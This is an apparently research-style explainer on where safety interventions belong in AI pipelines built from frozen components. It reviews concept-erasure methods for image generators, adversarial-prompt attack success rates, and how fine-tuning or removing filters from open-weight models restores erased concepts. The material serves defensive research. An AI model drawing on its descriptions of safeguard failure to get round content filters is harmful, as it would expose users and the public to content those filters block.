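# Where safety interventions should sit in pipelines built from frozen pretrained components

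## How products are assembled from frozen models, and where safety can be added

Many AI products combine models trained by different organisations. A company that offers photo search, or an assistant that describes pictures, rarely trains every model in its product. It takes pretrained models, which another organisation has trained on a very large body of text or images, and builds the rest of the product around them without changing their weights (the numbers learned during training). A model whose weights are left unchanged is called a frozen component. The whole chain, in which each model's output is the next one's input, is called a pipeline.

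Developers can add safety measures at several points in that chain. A company that wants its image generator to stop producing nudity can change the frozen model that processes the user's request, change the component after it, or filter the finished picture. These placements differ in how well they withstand further training, how many products one change reaches, and which company can make the change. Researchers have tried them in image generators, vision-language models (language models that also accept pictures), text classifiers, chatbots and robots. European Union law assigns duties to the companies along the chain.

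### Why builders leave models frozen

A firm that stores its customers' photographs might want a search tool that finds pictures matching a typed phrase, a moderation classifier that flags violent pictures, and a captioning assistant that describes pictures to blind users. All three need a way to represent what a picture contains. An encoder provides this by turning an image or a text into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that inputs with similar content get nearby vectors. An encoder that several products reuse is called a shared encoder. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a widely reused example that puts images and captions into the same vector space.

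The search tool compares the vector of the typed phrase with the stored vectors of the photographs. The moderation classifier is a task head, a small trained part (often a single layer of weights) that turns the encoder's vector into a decision, here "violent" or "not violent". The captioning assistant passes the encoder's vectors through a projector, a small connecting layer, into a language model that writes the caption.

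The firm could in principle train its own encoder, but the cost deters most firms. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of image-and-text encoders trained on 40 billion examples, using up to 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Training a head takes very little compute by comparison.

Adjusting the borrowed encoder separately for each task would cost the firm less than starting over, but it would lose much of the benefit of sharing one encoder. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues point out in *DINOv3* (2025) that a single run of a frozen encoder over an image can serve many tasks. With three separately adjusted copies, the firm would have to run three large models on every photograph. It would also have to store all three, whereas a shared frozen encoder needs only one extra head per task. *ViT-Split* (2025) gives this reduction in storage as a reason for freezing. In *OmniStream*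 (2026), one strictly frozen vision model feeds components as different as ordinary task heads, a language model and a module that chooses a robot's movements.

Developers now normally build by reusing models in this way. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, and traces long family trees of models derived from earlier ones.

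### Fine-tuning and adapters

A frozen model is one whose weights the builder chooses not to change, but anyone who has the weights can change them. Fine-tuning does this by training a pretrained model further on new data, and full fine-tuning updates all the weights. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) class full fine-tuning as hard to reverse because the new behaviour can't be switched off separately, and undoing it requires a copy of the old weights.

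An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay unchanged. Some adapters are small modules placed between the model's layers. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a trained correction to an existing weight matrix W. The model then uses W + BA instead of W, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, as in an example from Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* documentation, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. A user of that software can load an adapter, switch to another, disable it or delete it with a single command.

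An adapter inside an encoder changes the encoder's vectors, even though the supplier's file is untouched and people still call the base frozen. *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* (2026) distinguishes a frozen setting, where training changes only the head, from an adapter setting, where training also adjusts weights injected into the encoder. The head receives the original encoder's vectors, with any safety properties they have, only in the frozen setting.

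### Three positions in one formula

The pipeline fits in a line:

output = G(E(x))

Here x is the input, E is the shared encoder and G is everything after it. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator in this form, where E is the text encoder that turns the user's request into vectors and G is the generative backbone that draws the image from them.

For most products it helps to split G into two parts, H and C, so that output = C(H(E(x))). H is the head, language model or generative backbone that does the product's own task. C is an output check, a filter or constraint that sits outside the model and acts on what it produces. A safety measure can then go into E, H or C.

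A measure in E can depend only on the input. The encoder gives a photograph the same vector whether the search tool or the moderation classifier uses it, so an edit to the encoder (a deliberate change to its weights for safety) cannot depend on the use. Suppose somebody edits the photo firm's encoder so that violent pictures get the same vectors as peaceful ones. The search tool can no longer pick out violent pictures on request, which may be what the firm wanted, but the moderation classifier can no longer detect violence, which was its only job.

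The encoder usually belongs to a component supplier, the organisation that publishes or sells the model. A product builder (here, the photo firm) can edit its own copy if it has the weights, but must then maintain that private version. If it only rents access over the internet, it cannot edit the encoder.

A head serves one task, so a safety measure there can be tailored to it. The photo firm could make its moderation classifier stricter for children's accounts without changing search or captions. Because the firm trained the head, it can retrain it without anyone's permission. However, the change doesn't make any other product safer. Most image generators have no small head to modify, so H is the generative backbone itself, a large model that the builder also took from someone else.

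The output check receives the pipeline's final output, and the builder can also give it the original input. *ShieldGemma 2*, by Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025), is a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind that classifies images as safe or unsafe and can be used with any image generator. Such a check suits outputs with enough content to inspect, such as a picture or a paragraph. It has very little to inspect when the output is a single word, such as "safe" from a moderation classifier.

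The product builder normally installs the output check, and users cannot tamper with it when it runs on the builder's own servers. They can when they download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and run it themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that users of such models can trivially disable content filters and other external safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that users can delete safety code, and adds that malicious users can also fine-tune away the safeguards inside the weights. Open weights therefore expose safeguards at every position, though the output check takes the least work to remove.

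### What no later part can recover

The case for working on the encoder, despite its bluntness, is that later components cannot distinguish two inputs if they receive only a vector that is the same for both. If E(x₁) = E(x₂), then G(E(x₁)) = G(E(x₂)) for any G. If G involves chance, as image generators do, the two inputs give the same distribution of outputs, though individual outputs may differ. This applies to existing heads and to any that an unknown company trains later. A measure in H or C offers nothing comparable, because a new product can be built without it.

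Information theory has a graded version. Let c be a yes-or-no fact about the input, such as whether a photograph shows a weapon. Write I(c; z) for the mutual information between c and z, which measures in bits how much z reveals about c. Then

I(c; G(E(x))) ≤ I(c; E(x))

so processing the vector further never adds information about the weapon. If half the photographs show weapons, c is worth one bit. Suppose an edit cuts what the vectors reveal to a tenth of a bit. The best possible head, of any size, would then guess right at most about 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin. The ceiling is firm, but 68 per cent is also a good deal more than "a tenth of a bit" might suggest. Small residues matter.

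There will usually be residues, because exact collisions are rare in some models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only language models, the family behind most chatbots, almost surely give any two different prompts different vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero under ordinary random starting weights and ordinary training. Coarse rounding or hand-set weights can still produce collisions.

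Image encoders that output a single vector can lose information. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits, but a vector of a thousand 32-bit numbers takes only 32,000, so some different pictures must share a vector. These are not necessarily pictures that a safety team would have chosen to treat as the same. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports very different images with almost identical vectors, which downstream applications then treat as the same.

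In practice, an edit tends to bring vectors close together but not make them equal, which weakens the argument more than it may seem to. A fixed G will normally respond to two nearby vectors in nearly the same way, but someone can train a new head to magnify the remaining difference. The guarantee therefore no longer covers every possible G. It covers only the components that somebody has tested, although the information left in the vectors still limits how well any G can tell them apart.

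The argument also depends on E staying in place. Tschannen and colleagues deliberately kept the architecture of the earlier SigLIP encoder so that existing users could swap in the new weights. The same compatibility lets a user who dislikes an edited encoder swap the unedited one back in. Fine-tuning E or adding an adapter also replaces it, though less visibly.

Finally, G may receive more than the vector. The photo firm's captioning assistant probably also accepts a typed question, and it might be given the file name. If the name is "knife_attack.jpg", editing the image encoder will not keep the attack out of the caption. The encoder itself can also supply more than one vector. In SigLIP 2, the image encoder computes a vector for each small square of the picture and then pools them into one. The search tool would normally use the pooled vector, but the captioning assistant may well use the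 separate ones, which can differ between two pictures even when their pooled vectors are the same.

### Leakage, reuse and responsibility

One test of a safety measure is whether it leaks, meaning that the information or behaviour it removed returns. This can happen through adaptation (any later training of a component or its attachments for a new use), a new head, or another route in the pipeline. A measure that works at release but leaks after a week of fine-tuning achieves little.

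The reuse test measures how many products one change can serve. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) argues for working on the encoder because several systems can benefit without anyone modifying the part of each that produces the output. If ten search tools, ten classifiers and ten captioning assistants share one encoder, a single edit could reach all thirty products, but how much work this saves depends on what the edit does to harmless inputs.

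| Where the measure goes | Models or rules to change | Search indexes to rebuild | Products to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, harmless vectors stay put | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Encoder, all vectors move | 21 | 10 | 30 |
| The part after the encoder | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Output check | 30 installations | 0 | 30 |

If editing the encoder changes all its vectors, the ten classifier heads and ten projectors no longer fit and need retraining. The edit then takes 31 jobs, compared with 30 for the alternative that was supposed to be more work. Designers of replacement encoders therefore try to keep the new vectors for ordinary inputs close to the old ones, as in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024).

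The search tools need extra work either way, because their indexes hold vectors made by the old encoder. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving completely to a new encoder means re-encoding every stored item, and that reusing the old index only postpones the work. Even an edit that leaves harmless pictures' vectors unchanged requires some re-encoding, since the old vectors of harmful pictures stay in the index until someone replaces them. Retraining a small head is quick, while re-encoding hundreds of millions of documents takes days of accelerator time. The table also leaves out the thirty-first product, which would inherit an encoder edit with no extra work but would start without protection under the other arrangements.

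Responsibility covers both who can apply a safety measure and who answers when it fails, and these may be different companies. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each company in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, note that an upstream update can break downstream products, and that the affected company may be unable to undo the damage without changing suppliers.

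This could easily happen to the photo firm. Its encoder supplier might remove information about violence from the vectors to make the search tools and captioning assistants it knows about safer. The supplier has no way of knowing that the photo firm runs a moderation classifier on the same vectors, and the firm may learn of the change only when violent pictures start getting past the classifier.

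## Erasing a concept in the text encoder of image generators

An image generator seldom has the photo firm's problem, because usually only the generative backbone uses its text encoder's vectors. Researchers can also compare positions directly in image generators by making the same edit in the encoder and in the backbone and seeing which one better stops the unwanted pictures.

### From prompt to picture

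Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) divides it into a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The text encoder, typically CLIP's, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector for each. The denoiser starts from random noise and removes a little at each of several dozen steps, leaving a compressed image that the decoder turns into pixels.

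At every step, the denoiser estimates the noise in the current image x_t given the text vectors c, written ε(x_t | c). It can also make this estimate for an empty prompt, ∅. The difference between the two estimates shows which way the prompt pushes the image.

Concept erasure changes a generator's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style, but draws everything else as before. The erasure also has to work on prompts that imply the concept without naming it. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that no longer draw a horse on request but still draw one when the prompt mentions a jockey at a racetrack.

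Researchers usually measure erasure by the attack success rate on adversarial prompts, which are written or optimised to bring the concept back. An automatic detector checks whether each picture contains the concept. For harmless prompts, researchers report FID, a statistical distance between the generator's pictures and a reference set (lower is better), and the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts (higher is better).

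### The same edit in two places

ESD (erased Stable Diffusion), a method from 2023, originally fine-tuned only the denoiser. For the concept's prompt c_e, it trains the model to produce this noise estimate:

ε₀(x_t | ∅) − η [ε₀(x_t | c_e) − ε₀(x_t | ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the original model's estimate and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose one number in the original estimate is 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the concept as the prompt. With η = 1, the target becomes 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, so the prompt now lowers the number by 0.3 instead of raising it by that amount.

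This handles ordinary requests much better than adversarial ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that adversarial prompts still brought nudity back in 73.24 per cent of attempts against ESD. Their own method, AdvUnlearn, puts such prompts into the training, with one optimisation problem inside another:

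- Outer level: choose the weights θ that minimise L_ESD(θ, c*) + γ L_retain(θ).
- Inner level: choose c*, among prompts close to c_e, to minimise L_attack(θ, c*).

The attack loss is small when the edited model's noise estimate for c* matches the original model's estimate for c_e. The inner level therefore finds a prompt that restores the concept under the current weights, and the outer level changes the weights to erase that prompt too. Training repeats this 1,000 times. The retain loss, scaled by γ, penalises any difference between the edited and original models' estimates on harmless prompts drawn from a set of 243.

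Zhang and colleagues first used adversarial training alone on the denoiser. This cut the attack success rate to 43.48 per cent but damaged the pictures, raising FID from 18.18 to 26.48. They then added the retain loss, which brought FID back down to 19.88 but raised the attack success rate to 64.79 per cent, so most of the gain in safety was lost. Next, they trained the text encoder with the same objective and left the denoiser unchanged.

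| Method | Component trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Moving AdvUnlearn from the denoiser to the encoder cut its attack success rate by two thirds at about the same FID. The pictures look about as realistic but follow their prompts less closely, which FID does not measure. The encoder version's CLIP score is 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model and 0.302 for ordinary ESD.

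Plain ESD in the encoder has by far the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it is nearly useless because the edit has also badly damaged harmless pictures, as its FID of 59.10 shows. A generator that can no longer draw recognisable people will pass any nudity test. Milder damage can also make a method with an acceptable FID look more effective than it is. When Farashah and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase one celebrity, only 70.8 per cent of the pictures for that person's prompts contained a detectable face, so part of the apparent success came from not drawing a face at all.

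One plausible reason to erase a concept in the encoder rather than the denoiser is that the denoiser receives the prompt only as vectors, so every rewording has to pass through the encoder first. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also argues that training CLIP's text encoder is as effective as training the denoiser, takes less computation and transfers better to other models.

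Although the encoder is smaller, AdvUnlearn trains slowly because it searches for adversarial prompts. At 78.57 seconds per iteration, 1,000 iterations take almost 22 hours on one graphics card. A faster search cuts this to about three and a half hours but raises the attack success rate from 21.13 to 28.87 per cent.

### Training without attacks

TEA (August 2026) avoids the search. Farashah and colleagues took 50 prompts describing nudity and had a language model write five anchor prompts for each, describing a similar scene without nudity, which gave 250 pairs. They then trained the text encoder to give the two prompts in each pair vectors that are hard to tell apart.

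The training is a game between the encoder and a discriminator, a small network that classifies each token's vector as coming from a concept prompt or an anchor prompt. One step improves the discriminator. The next changes the encoder so that the discriminator mistakes concept vectors for anchor vectors, and the two steps alternate. The encoder's loss is

L = λ_adv L_adv + λ_pres L_pres

The first term falls as the discriminator makes more of these mistakes. The second, the preservation loss, is the average of 1 − cos(new vector, original vector) over the tokens of the anchor prompts. A token contributes 0 if its vector still points in its original direction and 1 if it has rotated 90 degrees. Without this loss, the encoder could lower the first term by moving the anchor vectors towards the concept vectors, which would not erase the concept.

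To erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the paper uses the weights λ_adv = 0.5 and λ_pres = 1. Doubling λ_pres, the weight on preservation, improved the CLIP score slightly, from 30.65 to 30.97 (the paper multiplies the score by 100), but raised the attack success rate on one set of prompts from 1.20 to 11.20 per cent.

TEA aligns every token in the prompt, which matters because the encoder's attention layers spread information between tokens. In "a nude woman in a forest", they carry information about "nude" into the vectors for "woman" and "forest". When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that express the concept, the other tokens still let it through, and the attack success rate on that same set of prompts was 28.30 per cent.

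The full method cut the average attack success rate in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.58 to 1.14 per cent across three sets of adversarial prompts. On 4,703 prompts from real users, not designed as attacks, it removed more than 99 per cent of the exposed body parts the detector had found. In the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, the average attack success rate fell from 42.79 to 7.49 per cent.

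AdvUnlearn reached 1.38 per cent in the same test on version 1.4, so TEA is hardly any safer on these prompts. TEA's advantages are a higher CLIP score (30.72 against 29.17) and a shorter training time (about 5 seconds, against about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn according to Farashah and colleagues).

Edits to the denoiser can reach low rates too. SalUn, which fine-tunes selected denoiser weights, averaged 4.03 per cent, but its images were worse, with an FID of 36.44 against TEA's 13.96. GLoCE, which adds small modules to the denoiser, averaged 3.10 per cent with an FID close to TEA's, but it makes generation about 20 per cent slower. In a separate test on ten erased celebrities, an attacker with full access to the model succeeded 38 per cent of the time against GLoCE and 4 per cent against TEA. The main reasons to edit the encoder are therefore that good erasure there sacrifices less image quality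 or speed, and that it seems to better resist attackers who can inspect the weights.

FID scores should be compared only within one test. The same TEA encoder scores 13.96 on 5,000 pictures and 46.50 on 1,000.

### What the bound on risk guarantees

Farashah and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the edited generator draws the concept:

R_concept ≤ R_safe + ½ d

R_concept is the probability that a concept prompt produces the concept, and R_safe is the same probability for a concept-free prompt. The divergence d measures how well a fixed set of classifiers can separate concept vectors from safe vectors. Each classifier flags some share of each group, and d is twice the largest gap between the two shares for any classifier in the set, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

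Suppose the edited generator draws nudity for 1 per cent of concept-free prompts, and the best classifier flags 60 per cent of concept vectors and 45 per cent of safe ones. The gap is 0.15, so d = 0.30 and

R_concept ≤ 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16

Before the edit, the best classifier might flag 98 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of the other, a gap of 96 percentage points. The bound on the risk is then 97 per cent, which is too high to be useful. To guarantee a risk of at most 2 per cent, the edit would have to shrink the gap to one percentage point.

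To prove the bound, let h(z) be the probability that the frozen backbone draws the concept from the vectors z. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, "flag z if h(z) is above t" is a classifier. If the chosen set contains all of these classifiers, then at every threshold the shares of concept and safe vectors that get flagged differ by at most ½ d. Averaging each group's flagged share over all thresholds gives its average h, which is its risk, so the two risks also differ by at most ½ d.

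The function h is specific to one backbone. Another backbone may generate nudity from vectors that were harmless in the first, so the bound applies to it only if the set of classifiers also includes the threshold classifiers for the new h. The new backbone must also have a low risk on concept-free prompts and receive no information about the prompt other than the edited vectors.

Allowing every possible classifier makes the bound cover every backbone at once, but also makes it useless in practice. If different prompts keep different vectors, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved they almost surely do in decoder-only language models, then one possible classifier is a list of all the concept prompts' vectors. This classifier separates the groups perfectly, so d equals 2 and the bound allows a risk of 100 per cent.

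Farashah and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each prompt's average vector and found that the vectors had become harder to separate at every transformer layer, especially the last ones. But the denoiser is a large non-linear network that receives the token vectors individually, and it may pick up differences that a linear classifier misses in an average. The evidence that TEA works is still the measured attack success rates, though the bound explains why the training objective makes sense.

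### Prompts and inputs outside the bound

The bound is on the average risk over a distribution of concept prompts, but an attacker doesn't sample from that distribution. If one prompt in a hundred always produces nudity and the rest never do, the average risk is 1 per cent, but an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds every time.

Prompts that only hint at the concept may also fall outside the distribution. Wang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how smoothly pictures change with the model's internal activations, that erasure robust enough to block such prompts must disturb other concepts in proportion to their overlap with the erased one. They estimate that 89 per cent of the activation region for "dog" overlaps with those of neighbours such as "puppy", compared with 27 per cent for "castle". None of the thirteen erasure methods they tested both erased a concept strongly and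 preserved its neighbours well. STEREO, the most thorough, scored only 1.81 out of 100 for preserving neighbours after erasing "dog", and 31.96 after erasing "castle".

Some of this overlap may already exist in the encoder's vectors. Nine of ten concepts overlapped in the CLIP text vectors of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, but none of five overlapped in the vectors of T5, a text encoder that the newer generator FLUX uses. In TEA's tests on a CLIP encoder, erasing more celebrities made the others modestly less recognisable. A recognition program could identify the other celebrities in 89.7 per cent of pictures when one celebrity was erased and in 82.6 per cent when ten were.

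A concept can also reach the denoiser without passing through the text encoder, as when an image-editing tool starts from an existing picture. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested inputs other than text and found that erased concepts came back in over 90 per cent of pictures in the hardest setting. The tests covered edits to the denoiser, but an edited text encoder would probably do no better, because the prompt in that setting was empty.

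*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a concept's absence from the pictures doesn't prove that the model has lost it. Editing the encoder leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so the denoiser can still draw the concept. TEA's tests also leave out attackers who retrain the model, although *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) stresses that fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back.

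### Moving an edited encoder to another generator

In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) give a practical reason to expect that one edited text encoder could work in many products. Image generators use only a few text encoders, and people who fine-tune generators often leave the encoder unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tested such reuse with the encoder they had trained in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It cut the attack success rate from 95.74 to 16.20 per cent in version 1.5, a close relative. It worked much less well in DreamShaper and Protogen, two derivatives that users have customised more heavily. The rate fell from 90.14 to 61.27 per cent in DreamShaper and from 83.10 to 42.96 per cent in Protogen, and FID rose by about four points in both. These weaker results are what one would expect if further training had changed how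 those denoisers respond to the vectors. A product builder therefore could not rely on the result in version 1.5 to predict how well the encoder would work in DreamShaper.

Farashah and colleagues tested a transfer between less closely related generators, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX.1-dev, which comes from a different company. FLUX uses two text encoders, CLIP and T5, with the same architectures as two of the three in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers loaded edited versions of these encoders into FLUX without further training and used two detectors to judge the same pictures.

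| Set of adversarial prompts | NudeNet: original → edited | LlavaGuard: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% → 12.20% | 11.50% → 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% → 48.10% | 46.84% → 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% → 13.22% | 20.66% → 0.83% |

NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while LlavaGuard is a vision-language model that rates a picture against a safety policy. Farashah and colleagues inspected pictures that NudeNet had flagged after the edit and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs, so NudeNet's rates are probably too high. LlavaGuard's could be too low, but the comparison includes no human ratings to check this against. Both detectors find less nudity after the edit, but on the Ring-A-Bell prompts the reduction is a third by one detector and almost two thirds by the other.

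Studies that use the same detector can still report very different figures. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports a rate of 25.40 per cent for the unedited FLUX.1-dev on the MMA prompts, while Farashah and colleagues report 67.90 per cent, though both used NudeNet. A safety claim for a transferred encoder therefore means little without the unedited model's rate from the same test.

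Lee and colleagues were testing their own encoder edit, HiRM. It changes only the first block of layers in CLIP's text encoder, but its training objective concerns the last block, where the meaning of the whole prompt has come together. The loss is the average over tokens of

‖h_t − k r_t‖²

where h_t is the last block's vector for token t, r_t is a random direction and k sets the length. Training thus sends the concept's final vectors somewhere meaningless. An earlier attempt aimed at the first block's own output and wrecked the encoder, with the CLIP score dropping from 0.310 to 0.187. Early layers hold features that many concepts share. A second version of HiRM replaces the random direction with a safe meaning, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh".

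Replacing FLUX's CLIP encoder with the edited one, while leaving T5 unchanged, cut attack success rates on three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 87–88 per cent to 38–44 per cent, with no change in the CLIP score. The effect is surprisingly large, because CLIP gives FLUX only one summary vector for the prompt, while the unedited T5 provides the vectors for individual tokens. But the resulting model is still far from safe. CA, an erasure method that fine-tuned FLUX's backbone directly, reduced the rates to 6–12 per cent. Another CLIP encoder, edited with Diff-QuickFix, left them at 52–64 per cent, so transfer depends on the edit as well as on the generator.

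Lee and colleagues also put the HiRM encoder into Stable Diffusion with an adapter that improves how its images look. In their examples, the dog disappears and the cats and lakes remain, but they give no success rates for this test.

An edited CLIP can be used in products other than image generators. *CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) changed both of CLIP's encoders and tested the result in image classification, search and image generation. In a search test, the right picture came first for 3.37 per cent of queries about the erased concept, down from 28.61 per cent, and for 17.71 per cent of all other queries, down from 22.76 per cent. One edit reached several products, but the search tool would lose more than a fifth of its correct first results on harmless queries.

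### Editing the encoder and the denoiser together

An encoder edit and a denoiser edit change different weights, so a builder can use both. In FLUX, Lee and colleagues added the HiRM encoder to backbones that other methods had already edited. On one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the attack success rate fell from 41.05 to 12.63 per cent for ESD and from 29.47 to 3.16 per cent for EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX. With HiRM alone, it was 37.89 per cent. CLIP scores hardly changed. But with CA, the attack success rate on the MMA prompts rose slightly, from 3.20 to 4.40 per cent.

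The side effects can also add up. Lee and colleagues paired a Stable Diffusion denoiser, from which a method called SPEED had erased 50 celebrities, with a text encoder that HiRM had edited to erase nudity. The 50 stayed erased, but the share of pictures in which celebrities who had not been erased were still recognisable fell from 88.48 to 79.30 per cent, although neither edit targeted them.

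## How fine-tuning brings erased concepts back

Product builders often fine-tune an image generator before offering it to users, for example to teach it a client's cartoon characters or a house style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can bring back concepts the supplier erased, even when the training pictures are unrelated to them. They call this concept resurgence. A builder can cause it without meaning to or knowing that the erasure has been undone.

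### Seven methods before and after ordinary training

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four separate tasks: erasing 100 celebrities; cars, ships and birds; unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment); and the film character Iron Man. They then fine-tuned each edited model on pictures that excluded the erased concept. After the celebrity erasure, for instance, they trained for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. The table gives the share of pictures in which an automatic classifier found the erased concept, before and after this training.

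| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

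A good score at release doesn't guarantee that a concept will stay erased. EraseDiff removed the three objects almost perfectly, but ordinary training then reversed nearly all of the erasure. UCE's scores hardly changed in any column, even though its model was trained more extensively. Suriyakumar and colleagues updated all the weights after UCE but trained only a LoRA adapter after the other methods.

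UCE's result on unsafe content is less impressive than it looks because UCE had erased very little to begin with. The test used prompts that had produced inappropriate pictures at least 70 per cent of the time, and UCE's rate was 64.9 per cent. SalUn had also erased very little in the tests on objects and unsafe content. SDD has no figure for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to draw anything.

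Iron Man reappeared less often, in 36.7 per cent of images with EraseDiff and 10 to 27 per cent with five other methods, and did not reappear with UCE. This test used only five prompts, so the figures are rough. The paper reports results for three of the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. ESD again lost most of its effect, as the rate of erased content rose from 29.1 to 92.9 per cent for celebrities and from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent for unsafe content. UCE again prevented the celebrities from reappearing.

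Much less training can bring erased concepts back. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning brought recognition back up to 12 per cent. With 1,000 steps but only 50 pictures, it reached 16 per cent.

Erased objects occasionally appeared in images prompted for something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane. This happened in under 1 per cent of 2,000 prompts for every method, but a builder who tests only prompts that name the erased concept would never find it.

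### Why harmless training can restore a concept

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a very simple generator whose noise estimate is a matrix W multiplied by the noisy picture. Certain directions in the space of pictures carry the erased concept. Together they form a subspace C, and perfect erasure makes W zero on it. The fine-tuning pictures push the weights along directions that span another subspace, S. The part of this push that falls inside C satisfies

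‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ

Here ∇L is the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, and P_C keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in C. The number α_t is the share of the original picture's variance left at noise level t. The overlap γ ranges from 0, when S contains a direction at right angles to C, to 1, when S lies entirely inside C.

Even a small overlap can let fine-tuning restore an erased concept. Suppose a model has two weights and the concept depends only on the first, which erasure changed from 1 to 0. Fine-tuning then moves the weights along the direction (0.1, 0.995), about 84 degrees from the concept's direction. The overlap γ is only 0.1² = 0.01, but each step of length 1 adds 0.1 to the first weight, so ten steps return it to 1. The first weight would have stayed at 0 only if fine-tuning had moved the weights exactly along (0, 1).

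A second bound concerns how far the weights move. The minimum change inside C is proportional to

√(1 − α_t) √γ / (α_t λ + 1 − α_t)

where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along any direction in C. With α_t = 0.75, reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 makes the minimum change almost four times as large. When the pictures hardly vary in the concept's direction, the training loss hardly depends on the corresponding weights, so a small push carries them a long way. Leaving the erased concept out of the training pictures may therefore make its return easier.

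Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two subspaces overlap. Their formula supports this less well than the example suggests, because γ measures the overlap only for the direction in S that overlaps least with C. A varied set of pictures will probably include some direction at right angles to C, which makes γ 0. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the concept may still return. The analysis also covers only linear models, and its generator takes no text prompt, so it cannot compare editing the denoiser with editing the text encoder.

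### When the text encoder stays frozen

All seven methods edit the denoiser. UCE changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text vectors enter, while SalUn and SHS first identify the weights that matter most for the concept. *Unstable Unlearning* tests no edits to the text encoder and does not specify whether the encoder stayed frozen during later fine-tuning.

In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) erased Van Gogh's style from the denoiser of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, then trained the denoiser on pictures in other styles while keeping the encoder frozen. After 1,000 steps of erasure with ESD, this training brought the style back in up to 100 per cent of test pictures. The denoiser can therefore recover a concept on its own, so freezing an unedited encoder does not protect an edit further along the pipeline.

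Freezing an *edited* encoder should work better, though this is an inference. Training cannot change frozen weights, so it cannot refill the erased directions in the way the linear analysis describes, and the vectors cannot come to contain more information about the concept than they did at release. This case is realistic because, as Fuchi and Takagi observe, people who fine-tune generators often leave the text encoder alone.

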